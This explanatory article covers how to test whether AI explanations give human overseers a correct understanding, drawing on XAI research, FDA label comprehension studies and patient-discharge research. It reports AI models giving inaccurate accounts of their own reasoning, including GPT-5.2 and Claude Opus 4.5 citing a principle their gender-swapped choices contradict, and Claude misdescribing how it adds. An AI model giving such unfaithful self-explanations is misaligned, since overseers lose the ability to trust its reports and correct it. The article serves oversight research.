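# How to test whether AI explanations give human overseers a correct understanding

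## What it means for an overseer to understand an AI's explanation

An overseer is a person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Overseers often work from explanations of why a system gave an output or what that output does. These explanations are usually in words and often come from the AI itself. An explanation can give its reader a correct picture of the system, or it can make the reader more confident but no better informed. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have developed ways to tell which has happened.

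*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the bad outcome. The researchers tested 18 language models, partly on moral dilemmas about a vehicle and two groups of pedestrians. In one dilemma, the vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the same choice, since the numbers were still equal, but GPT-5.2 swerved. In both answers the men die and the women live, so gender probably mattered more than the stated principle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

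Most explanations in the study were better than this one, and on average the explanations helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. But between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on the model, were highly misleading, and an overseer who reads a single explanation cannot easily tell whether it is one of them.

### Overseers and scalable oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. In one of its examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Radiologists and emergency clinicians use the tool's flags to make diagnoses. The overseers are a senior radiologist, who audits those diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer, who watches for drift, a change over time in how well the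 tool performs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and a design that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

A senior radiologist can check the CT tool by reading the scan. Oversight is harder when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training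 an AI. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight" for supervising AI that is more skilled than its overseers, because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over many outputs.

Both problems already exist. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and paid human raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the raters, who were not professional fact-checkers, were right 75.1 per cent of the time. On quantity, Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 per cent or more of the companies' new code, and they argue that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem with agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on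 their own and produce intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

An overseer who cannot do the task, or cannot read all of the output, has to learn the relevant facts some other way, and the AI is the obvious source. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, aims for human feedback as good as it would be if the person understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. People would not understand a superhuman system's reasons by default, so the plan uses AI to make them understandable. Its example is a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

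Some evidence suggests that an unreliable AI can still help people. Bowman and colleagues tested this with sandwiching, which uses tasks where the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. People who questioned an error-prone chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results came from only four people on each of two tasks. The DeepMind plan also warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues observed a similar problem when raters saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict. These raters showed overreliance, meaning that they accepted the AI's output when it was wrong. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence avoided the problem.

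### Four links from explanation to action

For an explanation to improve oversight, four things have to go right:

1. The explanation is faithful: it matches what actually drove the model's output.
2. The overseer takes in what it says.
3. The overseer's resulting mental model is correct. A mental model is the picture a person holds of how a system works, from which they infer what it will do.
4. The overseer acts on that mental model, for instance by rejecting a bad output.

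Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar chain in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, in which good explanations produce good mental models, which produce appropriate trust and good performance. They presented it as a hypothesis that needs testing, which makes sense because any one of the four links can fail even when the others hold.

**Faithfulness.** Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. An overseer who believes this explanation is wrong about the mechanism but will still correctly predict 95 and every other sum the model gets right. That is enough for someone who only needs to know what totals the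 model will give, but it might not be for someone who needs to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

An overseer can have a correct mental model of an AI tool without taking in its explanation. Suppose the hospital's CT tool gives a scan a low score and correctly notes that the patient moved, leaving the scan too blurred to show a small bleed. The senior radiologist skips the note, but she reads the scan herself because she has spent months watching the tool miss bleeds on blurred scans. Her mental model is right and she acts on it, with no help from the explanation. A newer colleague who skipped the same note would not have that experience to rely on.

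Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers with two parts: a selector that highlights some of the words, and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. The highlight is faithful by the usual standard because the predictor has no other input, and a reader will naturally assume that the meaning of the words drove the decision. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For one system that classified film reviews, their predictions were right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They note that this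 does not prove the predictor used the pattern, but it does mean that a reader can see a faithful highlight and still form the wrong mental model of the system.

Gaube and colleagues observe that intervening takes control as well as understanding, and that some organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A clinical safety officer might know exactly which scans the tool gets wrong but have no authority to withdraw it. An overseer can also know that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something.

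### Plausible, faithful and simulatable explanations

An explanation is plausible if readers find it sensible, and faithful if it is true of the model. Readers' approval cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the example of a judge to show the danger of confusing the two. The judge receives a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, together with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so some mismatch with the model is unavoidable, and the explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

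An explanation is simulatable if a person can use it to predict the model's outputs. An explanation may reveal the output it explains, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's outputs on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the input, such as a dilemma with the genders swapped. They call this measure counterfactual simulatability.

Usage is not settled. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which brings faithfulness very close to simulatability. By that standard Claude's story about carrying the 1 could pass as faithful, at least for sums the model gets right. An overseer who worries about hidden reasons needs the stricter sense, in which the explanation has to match the process. With that sense in place, none of the three qualities guarantees another:

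| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Simulatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures | Yes | No | No |
| Claude's account of carrying the 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A printout of a model's weights | No | Yes | No |
| A loan model's true statement that it rejects any form typed in capitals | No | Yes | Yes |

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the printout example. It notes that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are perfectly faithful but almost useless to a human reader. The loan model is an invented example. Its rule would be an absurd lending policy, so most readers would doubt it, but anyone who took it literally could predict which forms the model would reject.

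These gaps matter because readers notice and reward plausibility. Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between how plausible people judged an explanation and how well it predicted the model's behaviour. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly explanations may make them more plausible but less faithful. There is also reason to doubt self-explanations, the accounts that models give of their own behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. The evidence on whether self-explanations help is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that they helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models tested, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit for two Qwen models, perhaps because it used different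 tasks.

A reader has false understanding when they are confident that they understand something but have a wrong or empty mental model of it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe one way this happens, in which a convincing but wrong self-explanation produces unsupported confidence. A faithful explanation can also produce false understanding, as the highlighted film reviews show.

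### Three families of test

Asking overseers whether they understood an explanation measures only whether they feel they understood it, so better tests have them use the explanation. They can explain it back, predict what the AI will do, or try to catch the AI's mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues list versions of all three as ways to draw out a person's mental model, although their version of the third has people look for faults in an explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) treats how well the person and AI perform together as a separate measure.

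Having overseers explain back what they were told checks whether they took it in and exposes part of their mental model. In teach-back, the best-known form, a person restates the information in their own words, someone corrects the gaps, and the person tries again. Bodkin and colleagues propose another form, comprehension audits, which are oral examinations of the people responsible for AI-assisted research. Restating an explanation does not check its faithfulness. A reader of GPT-5.2's first answer could pass by reporting that the model avoids active measures when the numbers are equal, whether or not it does.

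Asking that reader to predict the AI's behavior would have exposed the mistake, because it compares the reader's mental model with what the AI actually does. Such a test also measures something close to what an overseer needs to know. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, argues that overseeing a deployed system requires working out quickly how it will behave across a range of scenarios. However, a wrong prediction does not by itself show whether the explanation was unfaithful or the reader misunderstood it. A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation was faithful either, as the addition example shows.

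In an error-catching test, the overseer sees some correct outputs and some wrong ones and has to decide which to accept. This is the only family of tests that checks the overseer's actions, but a good score doesn't show that the earlier steps in the chain succeeded. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random meaningful words as important when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these markings than without them, without learning anything true about how the system reached its answers. Hoffman and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 1984 study, in which people could perform well on a simulated industrial process with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

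Using several tests helps locate a failure. An overseer who restates an explanation accurately but then predicts wrongly was probably given an unfaithful explanation, or read too much into a faithful one. If the overseer predicts well but still accepts bad outputs, the cause is more likely to be a lack of time or authority, or deference to the AI. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because results on one may not carry over to another. In a study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior.

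A correct mental model matters because an overseer has to deal with cases that no test included. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) reports that Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring a human-AI team's performance directly, because they think neither people's own ratings nor mental-model tests predict it. That is sound advice when the test cases resemble the work.

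## Deciding what the overseer must understand and what counts as passing

Testers should write the questions and correct answers for a test of understanding before the overseer sees the explanation. A tester who writes the questions by reading the explanation can only ask about what it mentions, so an explanation that omits the most important fact could still get a perfect score. Setting the passing standard early also stops people from lowering it after they see the results.

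Suppose a bank asks an AI system to propose a rule for personal loans, and a credit manager has to decide whether to adopt it. The rule approves people if repayments on all their debts, including the new loan, would take up no more than 35 per cent of their income and they have missed no payments in the past year. It refuses everyone else. The AI explains that people who meet both conditions can afford the loan and have a reliable record, and that past borrowers who met them defaulted half as often as others. It does not mention that the code calculates income from the last three months of deposits.

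The list of necessary facts must therefore come from the code, the bank's records, its lending policy and trial runs on made-up applicants. The correct answers must come from these sources too, because the explanation may be false.

### Three things to understand

Suppose Dana, a fruit picker, earns €36,000 a year, all of it between May and October. She applies for a loan in March. Her repayments would be €600 a month, a fifth of her average income, and she has never missed one. The manager could face three questions about her:

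- **What will the rule decide?** It will refuse her, because it finds no income in the last three months. This question is about how the model behaves.
- **Is that decision right?** Probably not, since she can afford the loan. This question is about whether a particular output is right, and answering it takes knowledge of Dana's finances and the bank's lending policy.
- **How often do seasonal workers default?** The explanation gives a figure for past borrowers, but all of them had year-round salaries. The right answer is that the explanation does not tell us. This question is about where the explanation stops applying.

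Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting the others right. The manager could know that the rule will refuse Dana but think the refusal is sensible, or know that the refusal is a mistake without knowing what caused it.

People seem especially bad at noticing where an explanation stops applying. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested this with 316 people and an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Others saw how the score would change if one factor changed. Each person answered ten questions, all of which included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". The chart gave enough information to answer only four of them.

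The charts were accurate, but people drew conclusions from them that they did not support. When people had only the first chart and a short note about it, 67.6 per cent of their answers to the answerable questions were correct, but they recognised only 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. With the second chart, they recognised 16.4 per cent. In earlier interviews, one participant saw that three factors had lowered a score and concluded that the applicant should increase them, although the chart did not show what an increase would do.

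Other participants practised with a chatbot that told them when a chart could not answer their question and showed them one that could. They later recognised 65.7 and 60.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions without its help. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they were not simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. A test needs both kinds of question to detect people who do that. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored six out of ten here without understanding anything.

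### Ranking the facts and writing the questions

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription, because buyers may have only the label to guide them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a label comprehension study, in which people read the label and answer questions about it. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies list the important messages in advance and prioritize those with the greatest clinical consequences. Companies may not need to test the rest.

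The credit manager's list might look like this:

| Rank | What the manager must know | What it concerns | Harm from getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule counts only the last three months of deposits as income | How the model behaves | The bank refuses seasonal workers and people returning from unpaid leave who could repay |
| 2 | The default figures come only from salaried borrowers | Where the explanation stops applying | The bank uses the rule for self-employed people without evidence that it works for them |
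| 3 | An approval is wrong if the "income" was really a one-off deposit, such as money from selling a car | Whether an output is right | Someone takes on a loan they cannot afford |
| 4 | The rule ignores payments missed more than a year ago | How the model behaves | The bank makes some riskier loans |

The order of the list is a judgement. Refusals come first because the bank will notice if the people it approved stop paying, but will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A manager more worried about unaffordable debt might put the third fact first. The list omits the AI's statistical method for choosing the two conditions because knowing it would not change the manager's decision.

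The list has already exposed a fault, because the explanation omits the top fact. Suppose the bank adds a sentence saying that the rule uses average deposits over the past three months. It can then test whether the manager has understood it:

- **Recall:** "What period does the rule use to calculate income?" The answer is the last three months.
- **Paraphrase:** "How would you explain to a new colleague how the rule calculates income?" A correct answer says, in the manager's own words, that recent deposits count and earlier earnings do not.
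- **New case:** The tester describes Dana's earnings and repayments, then asks, "What will the rule decide, and why?" The answer is that it will refuse her because she had no deposits in the last three months.

The new case is closest to the manager's real work and is probably the hardest of the three. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that people often understand single statements very well. In one study, 95 per cent understood that the dose of the heartburn drug omeprazole was one tablet. People may do worse when they have to combine several facts to decide whether a medicine is suitable for them.

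Much of FDA's advice on wording questions also applies to testing overseers. A person who knows nothing has a 50 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, so FDA recommends following it with "Why did you say that?" Multiple-choice questions should include "I don't know" to discourage guessing. A question should not help people answer a later one, so the manager should get Dana's case before the recall question, because asking about the period hints that it matters. FDA also lets people consult the label as they answer. That suits overseers who will have the explanation in front of them, but those who must act from memory should be tested without it.

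### What Article 14 requires

Credit assessment is one of the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, so Article 14 of the Act matters to a bank like this one. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after amendments in July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
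- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendments moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament updated in October 2026, gives the date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028.

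Article 14 qualifies all five abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate". It specifies no test, measure or pass mark, and it does not explicitly require anyone to check that a particular overseer has understood. It covers the system's limitations but not those of an explanation, although correct interpretation could arguably include them. A provider could give a credit manager clear documentation, and the manager might still not realise that the rule will refuse Dana.

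Technical standards may eventually add detail, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those meant to support the Act's high-risk rules, on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still in development. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that organisations evaluate what people have learned from their training. It also suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises governance frameworks more broadly for describing what overseers must be able to do but offering little on whether they realistically can.

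### Setting a pass mark

Under FDA's approach, the company sets a target score for each of the most important messages before the study begins, based on the message's medical significance. The label passes only if the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is above the target, so a sample score just above the target is not enough.

FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* tested a draft label for naloxone, an emergency treatment for opioid overdose, on 710 people. FDA set a target of 90 per cent for calling 911 immediately, 85 per cent for the other emergency steps and 80 per cent for background facts, such as what the drug is for. To meet a target, the lower end of the confidence interval had to reach it, and the label met six of its eight targets. On calling 911, 90.3 per cent of people gave a correct or acceptable answer, but the label missed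 the target because the interval started at 87.9 per cent. With 710 people, it needed a score of about 92 per cent.

FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers argued that the result was close to the target and that the scoring was strict. Of the 69 people who got the 911 step wrong, 22 mentioned calling 911 elsewhere in the interview, though that does not prove they would have called immediately. These arguments are reasonable, but the reviewers made them after seeing the results. Setting the target in advance was still useful, because FDA had to explain publicly why it accepted a label that missed the target.

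The scoring rules matter as much as the target. When FDA counted acceptable answers, 93.8 per cent of people passed on repeating the dose, but only 70.4 per cent were strictly correct. A bank should likewise decide in advance whether a manager can pass by saying "it looks at recent income" or has to say "three months".

Small tests show less than their scores suggest. Suppose 20 overseers answer Dana's case and all of them get it right. If *p* is the true share of overseers who would do so, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times, or *p*^20. The lower confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

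*p*^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A perfect score therefore supports only about 86 per cent comprehension at 95 per cent one-sided confidence. FDA's two-sided interval is stricter and amounts to 97.5 per cent one-sided confidence, which lowers the figure to 83 per cent. Twenty out of 20 would then miss a target of 85 per cent. The same formula gives the smallest group that could pass if nobody makes a mistake:

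| Target | People needed at 95% one-sided confidence | People needed at FDA's 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 17 |
| 85% | 19 | 23 |
| 90% | 29 | 36 |
| 95% | 59 | 72 |

Mistakes raise these numbers quickly. At 95 per cent confidence, a 90 per cent target requires 46 people if one of them answers wrongly.

Some tests use a simpler pass mark. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of European medicine leaflets that required 16 of 20 people to answer correctly. Although 16 is 80 per cent of the sample, it shows only that at least about 60 per cent of all readers would understand, at 95 per cent one-sided confidence. A test of this size can still find serious faults. The European Commission's own leaflet design reached the pass mark on only 3 of 15 key points.

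This arithmetic assumes that the people tested resemble the people who will do the job and that nobody guesses on the test. If 80 per cent know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, about 90 per cent will get it right.

Many AI systems have only a few overseers. A bank with three credit managers can test all of them, so it doesn't need to estimate how a wider group would do. It still has to estimate how each manager would do on other cases. If one manager correctly predicts the rule's decision for 20 randomly chosen applicants, the same calculation suggests that she would be right for at least 86 per cent of similar applicants. But a random sample might contain no seasonal workers, so the tester should deliberately add cases like Dana's.

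### Averages and must-pass facts

An average can hide a failure on the fact that matters most. Yang and colleagues describe a trial label for a contraceptive pill on which at least 95 per cent of 163 people understood 10 of the 11 main messages, but only 89 per cent understood that people who have had a blood clot should not take it. Similarly, in the naloxone results, people averaged almost 95 per cent across checking for an overdose, giving a dose and calling 911, but only 81.1 per cent described the whole sequence acceptably, against a target of 85. Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020), in *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone*, say that the label also came close to this target, which seems generous because the entire confidence interval, from 78.0 to 83.9 per cent, was below it.

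Yang and colleagues recommend choosing "must-pass" safety messages in advance and revising the document until readers meet the target on each one, both overall and within important subgroups. An overall score can hide large differences between readers. In the naloxone study, 94.7 per cent of people with normal literacy passed the 911 question, compared with 81.4 per cent of those with low literacy. A bank might compare the scores of new and experienced managers.

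Each additional must-pass fact makes it more likely that a competent person will fail. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has only a 77 per cent chance of getting five right, if the questions are independent. The must-pass list should therefore be short. The credit manager might have to get the first two facts in the table right but be allowed a mistake on the others. How deeply she must know each fact is a separate decision, which comprehension audits handle by setting tiers of depth.

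The bank also has to decide what to do when managers fail the test. If most managers miss the same fact, the explanation is probably at fault. FDA recommends asking people why they answered wrongly, so that the company knows what to change on the label. If only one manager fails, she probably needs more training. The bank should then test her on a new case, since she may have memorised the answer to Dana's.

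## Why overseers' own sense of understanding is a poor measure

Writing questions and scoring answers takes time. It would be much cheaper to ask the credit manager whether she understood the explanation, or to have her rate its clarity out of five. Researchers often evaluate AI explanations this way, as Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) note in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*

She can only report the gaps she has noticed. If she read the first version of the bank's explanation and assumed that the rule uses a year's earnings, she wouldn't feel confused. She would sincerely say that she understood, and she would still get Dana's case wrong. Satisfaction ratings are even less informative, because few readers would complain about a false explanation as sensible as GPT-5.2's.

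### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far people overrate their understanding of everyday things. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
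3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their studies put it at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The explanations were often very thin. Keil recalls in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that people explaining a cylinder lock or a flush toilet might produce only one or two correct components.

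The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People easily notice when they can't name a country's capital, but gaps in their explanation of a lock are harder to notice because nobody has a clear idea of what a complete one would contain. People may also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts interact. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another possible confusion, between knowing how to operate a device and knowing what happens inside it. A manager who uses the loan rule every day, and knows that its inputs include income and missed payments, could make both mistakes.

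Expertise does not reliably prevent people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. This is a problem for oversight because most overseers work in the field they trained in. There is weaker evidence that people overrate themselves most on subjects they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor found this in earlier work but found no direct effect in a 2024 experiment with 255 students.

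Reading an explanation can further inflate people's sense of understanding. Keil describes false "rushes" of insight, in which people feel they have learned something when their understanding has not improved. He also cites studies in which students believed they had understood a passage deeply but had missed outright contradictions in it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier.

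### The same illusion with explanations of AI

Rozenblit and Keil asked about things people had known for years, whereas an overseer has usually just read an explanation. Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to that situation. Their participants played private lenders on a loan website and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could also invent a borrower and see how changing the details affected the prediction.

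Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did so alone online. They rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Time of rating | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
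| After predicting the AI's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, on a scale where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each fact. But after seeing their test results, they rated themselves lower than they had before reading any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the supervised group 2.85. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing would give an average of 6/5 + 2/3, or about 1.9. People had therefore learned something, but much less than they thought.

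Writing an explanation clearly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a researcher was present. People working alone spent 6.7 minutes on the explanation, compared with 10.9 for those with a researcher, and barely changed their ratings. They were also more confident in their predictions, though they did slightly worse. A busy overseer who fills in a form between cases is probably more like the people working alone than like someone on a supervised call.

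The study's participants were not professional lenders, and most of the questions were hard because they required placing the AI's prediction within a band of about 20 percentage points. Everyone who took the prediction test had already seen explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved predictions. It does show that after getting most of the test wrong, participants felt about as sure of their understanding as they had before it, until they saw their results.

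### Patients who believe they understood

Hospitals face a similar problem when they send patients home with instructions. For *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (2009), Engel, Heisler and colleagues interviewed 140 patients or their carers after visits to emergency departments in two American health systems. People rated their understanding of the diagnosis and its cause, the care received, the care needed afterwards, and when to come back. The researchers then compared what people recalled with the patients' medical records.

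Of these patients, 78 per cent had a gap in at least one of the four areas, and 51 per cent had gaps in two or more. Patients reported difficulty only 20 per cent of the time when they had a gap, so a nurse who relied on their reports would have missed four gaps out of five. About a third of the gaps concerned care after leaving hospital, which patients had to manage themselves, and only 15 per cent concerned the diagnosis and its cause.

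Anything short of complete agreement with the record counted as a gap, so some gaps may have been harmless. The interviews also tested memory, so a patient could have understood an instruction and then forgotten it. That difference matters when deciding how to help, but a patient who has forgotten the dose is no safer than one who never understood it.

For *Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions* (2013), Hvidt, Madsen and colleagues questioned 102 patients leaving a short-stay hospital unit in Denmark. Depending on the topic, between 87.9 and 100 per cent said they understood what staff had told them. Patients aged 65 and over rated their understanding much the same as younger patients did. But when the researchers checked the answers against discharge letters, only 54 per cent of the older patients had recalled their medication instructions correctly,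 compared with 78 per cent of the younger ones. In a bank, managers' ratings of their own understanding might likewise not show that new managers understand a rule less well than experienced ones.

People's ratings of their own understanding can also fail to show an improvement. *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions* (2015) reports a randomised trial in which teach-back appeared to improve patients' comprehension of their instructions but not their satisfaction or their sense of having understood.

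Some patients may say yes only because it is the expected answer. In a 2008 New York Times article about Engel's study, Dr Coleman said that when staff present the information and ask for questions, "the person nods his head, but they don't get it."

### When AI explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

Unlike the instructions patients receive, which are usually correct, an AI's explanation may argue for a wrong answer, and language models are good at making arguments sound convincing. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe fluent explanations that make people more confident in an AI and more reliant on it without consistently improving their accuracy.

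In the first experiment, 27 people worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles laid out as three-by-three grids. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI.

| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1–5) |
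|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence by only a fifth of a point and did not improve their accuracy. Some of the rise in confidence might have come from having a third look at the puzzle, since the experiment had no group that looked again without an explanation.

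Two larger experiments gave different kinds of support to separate groups of 20 people. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used questions that require reasoning about written arguments, taken from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. The table shows how often people were right and, where the researchers asked, how they rated their own understanding out of five.

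| What people saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: rating | LSAT: correct | LSAT: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.5% | – | 48.5% | – |
| AI-written explanation | 57.0% | 4.10 | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| Heatmap | 55.0% | 3.52 | – | – |
| Expert-written explanation | – | – | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| The AI's probability for each option | 60.5% | 4.21 | 47.0% | 3.26 |

The AI's explanations helped a lot on the LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can use a written argument directly when the question is also a written argument, but must turn a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. They did not test this idea.

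They also conclude that ratings are poor predictors of performance, but in both of these experiments the understanding ratings put the options in the same order as the scores. This suggests that ratings carry some information, though the evidence is weak. Each task had only three rated options, and the differences in rated understanding on the puzzles were not statistically significant.

Ratings were much less useful for judging whether an explanation was good enough. The AI-written explanations were rated 4.40 and 4.10 on the two tasks. But when the AI was wrong, people who read them found the right answer 47.5 per cent of the time on the LSAT and only 16.2 per cent of the time on the puzzles, the lowest rate of any group on that task. Someone who saw only the ratings would not expect such a difference.

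If fluency causes the problem, more persuasive writing should make it worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, so length is unlikely to account for differences between the styles.

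The researchers expected people's accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the four groups. However, people followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the somewhat persuasive style fell just short of significance, and the extreme style had less effect, perhaps because readers found it overdone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why people did not become more accurate by following a fairly accurate AI more often.

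The experiment found no evidence that explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. In every group, people were more often right when they felt more confident. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants learned whether they were right after each of their 20 decisions. Overseers seldom get such feedback, and a credit manager may never get it for the applicants she refuses. The analysis also tested whether accuracy rose with confidence, which could remain true even if an explanation made everyone too confident. Marusich and colleagues cite more direct evidence on overconfidence from Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy.

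### Measuring the confidence gap

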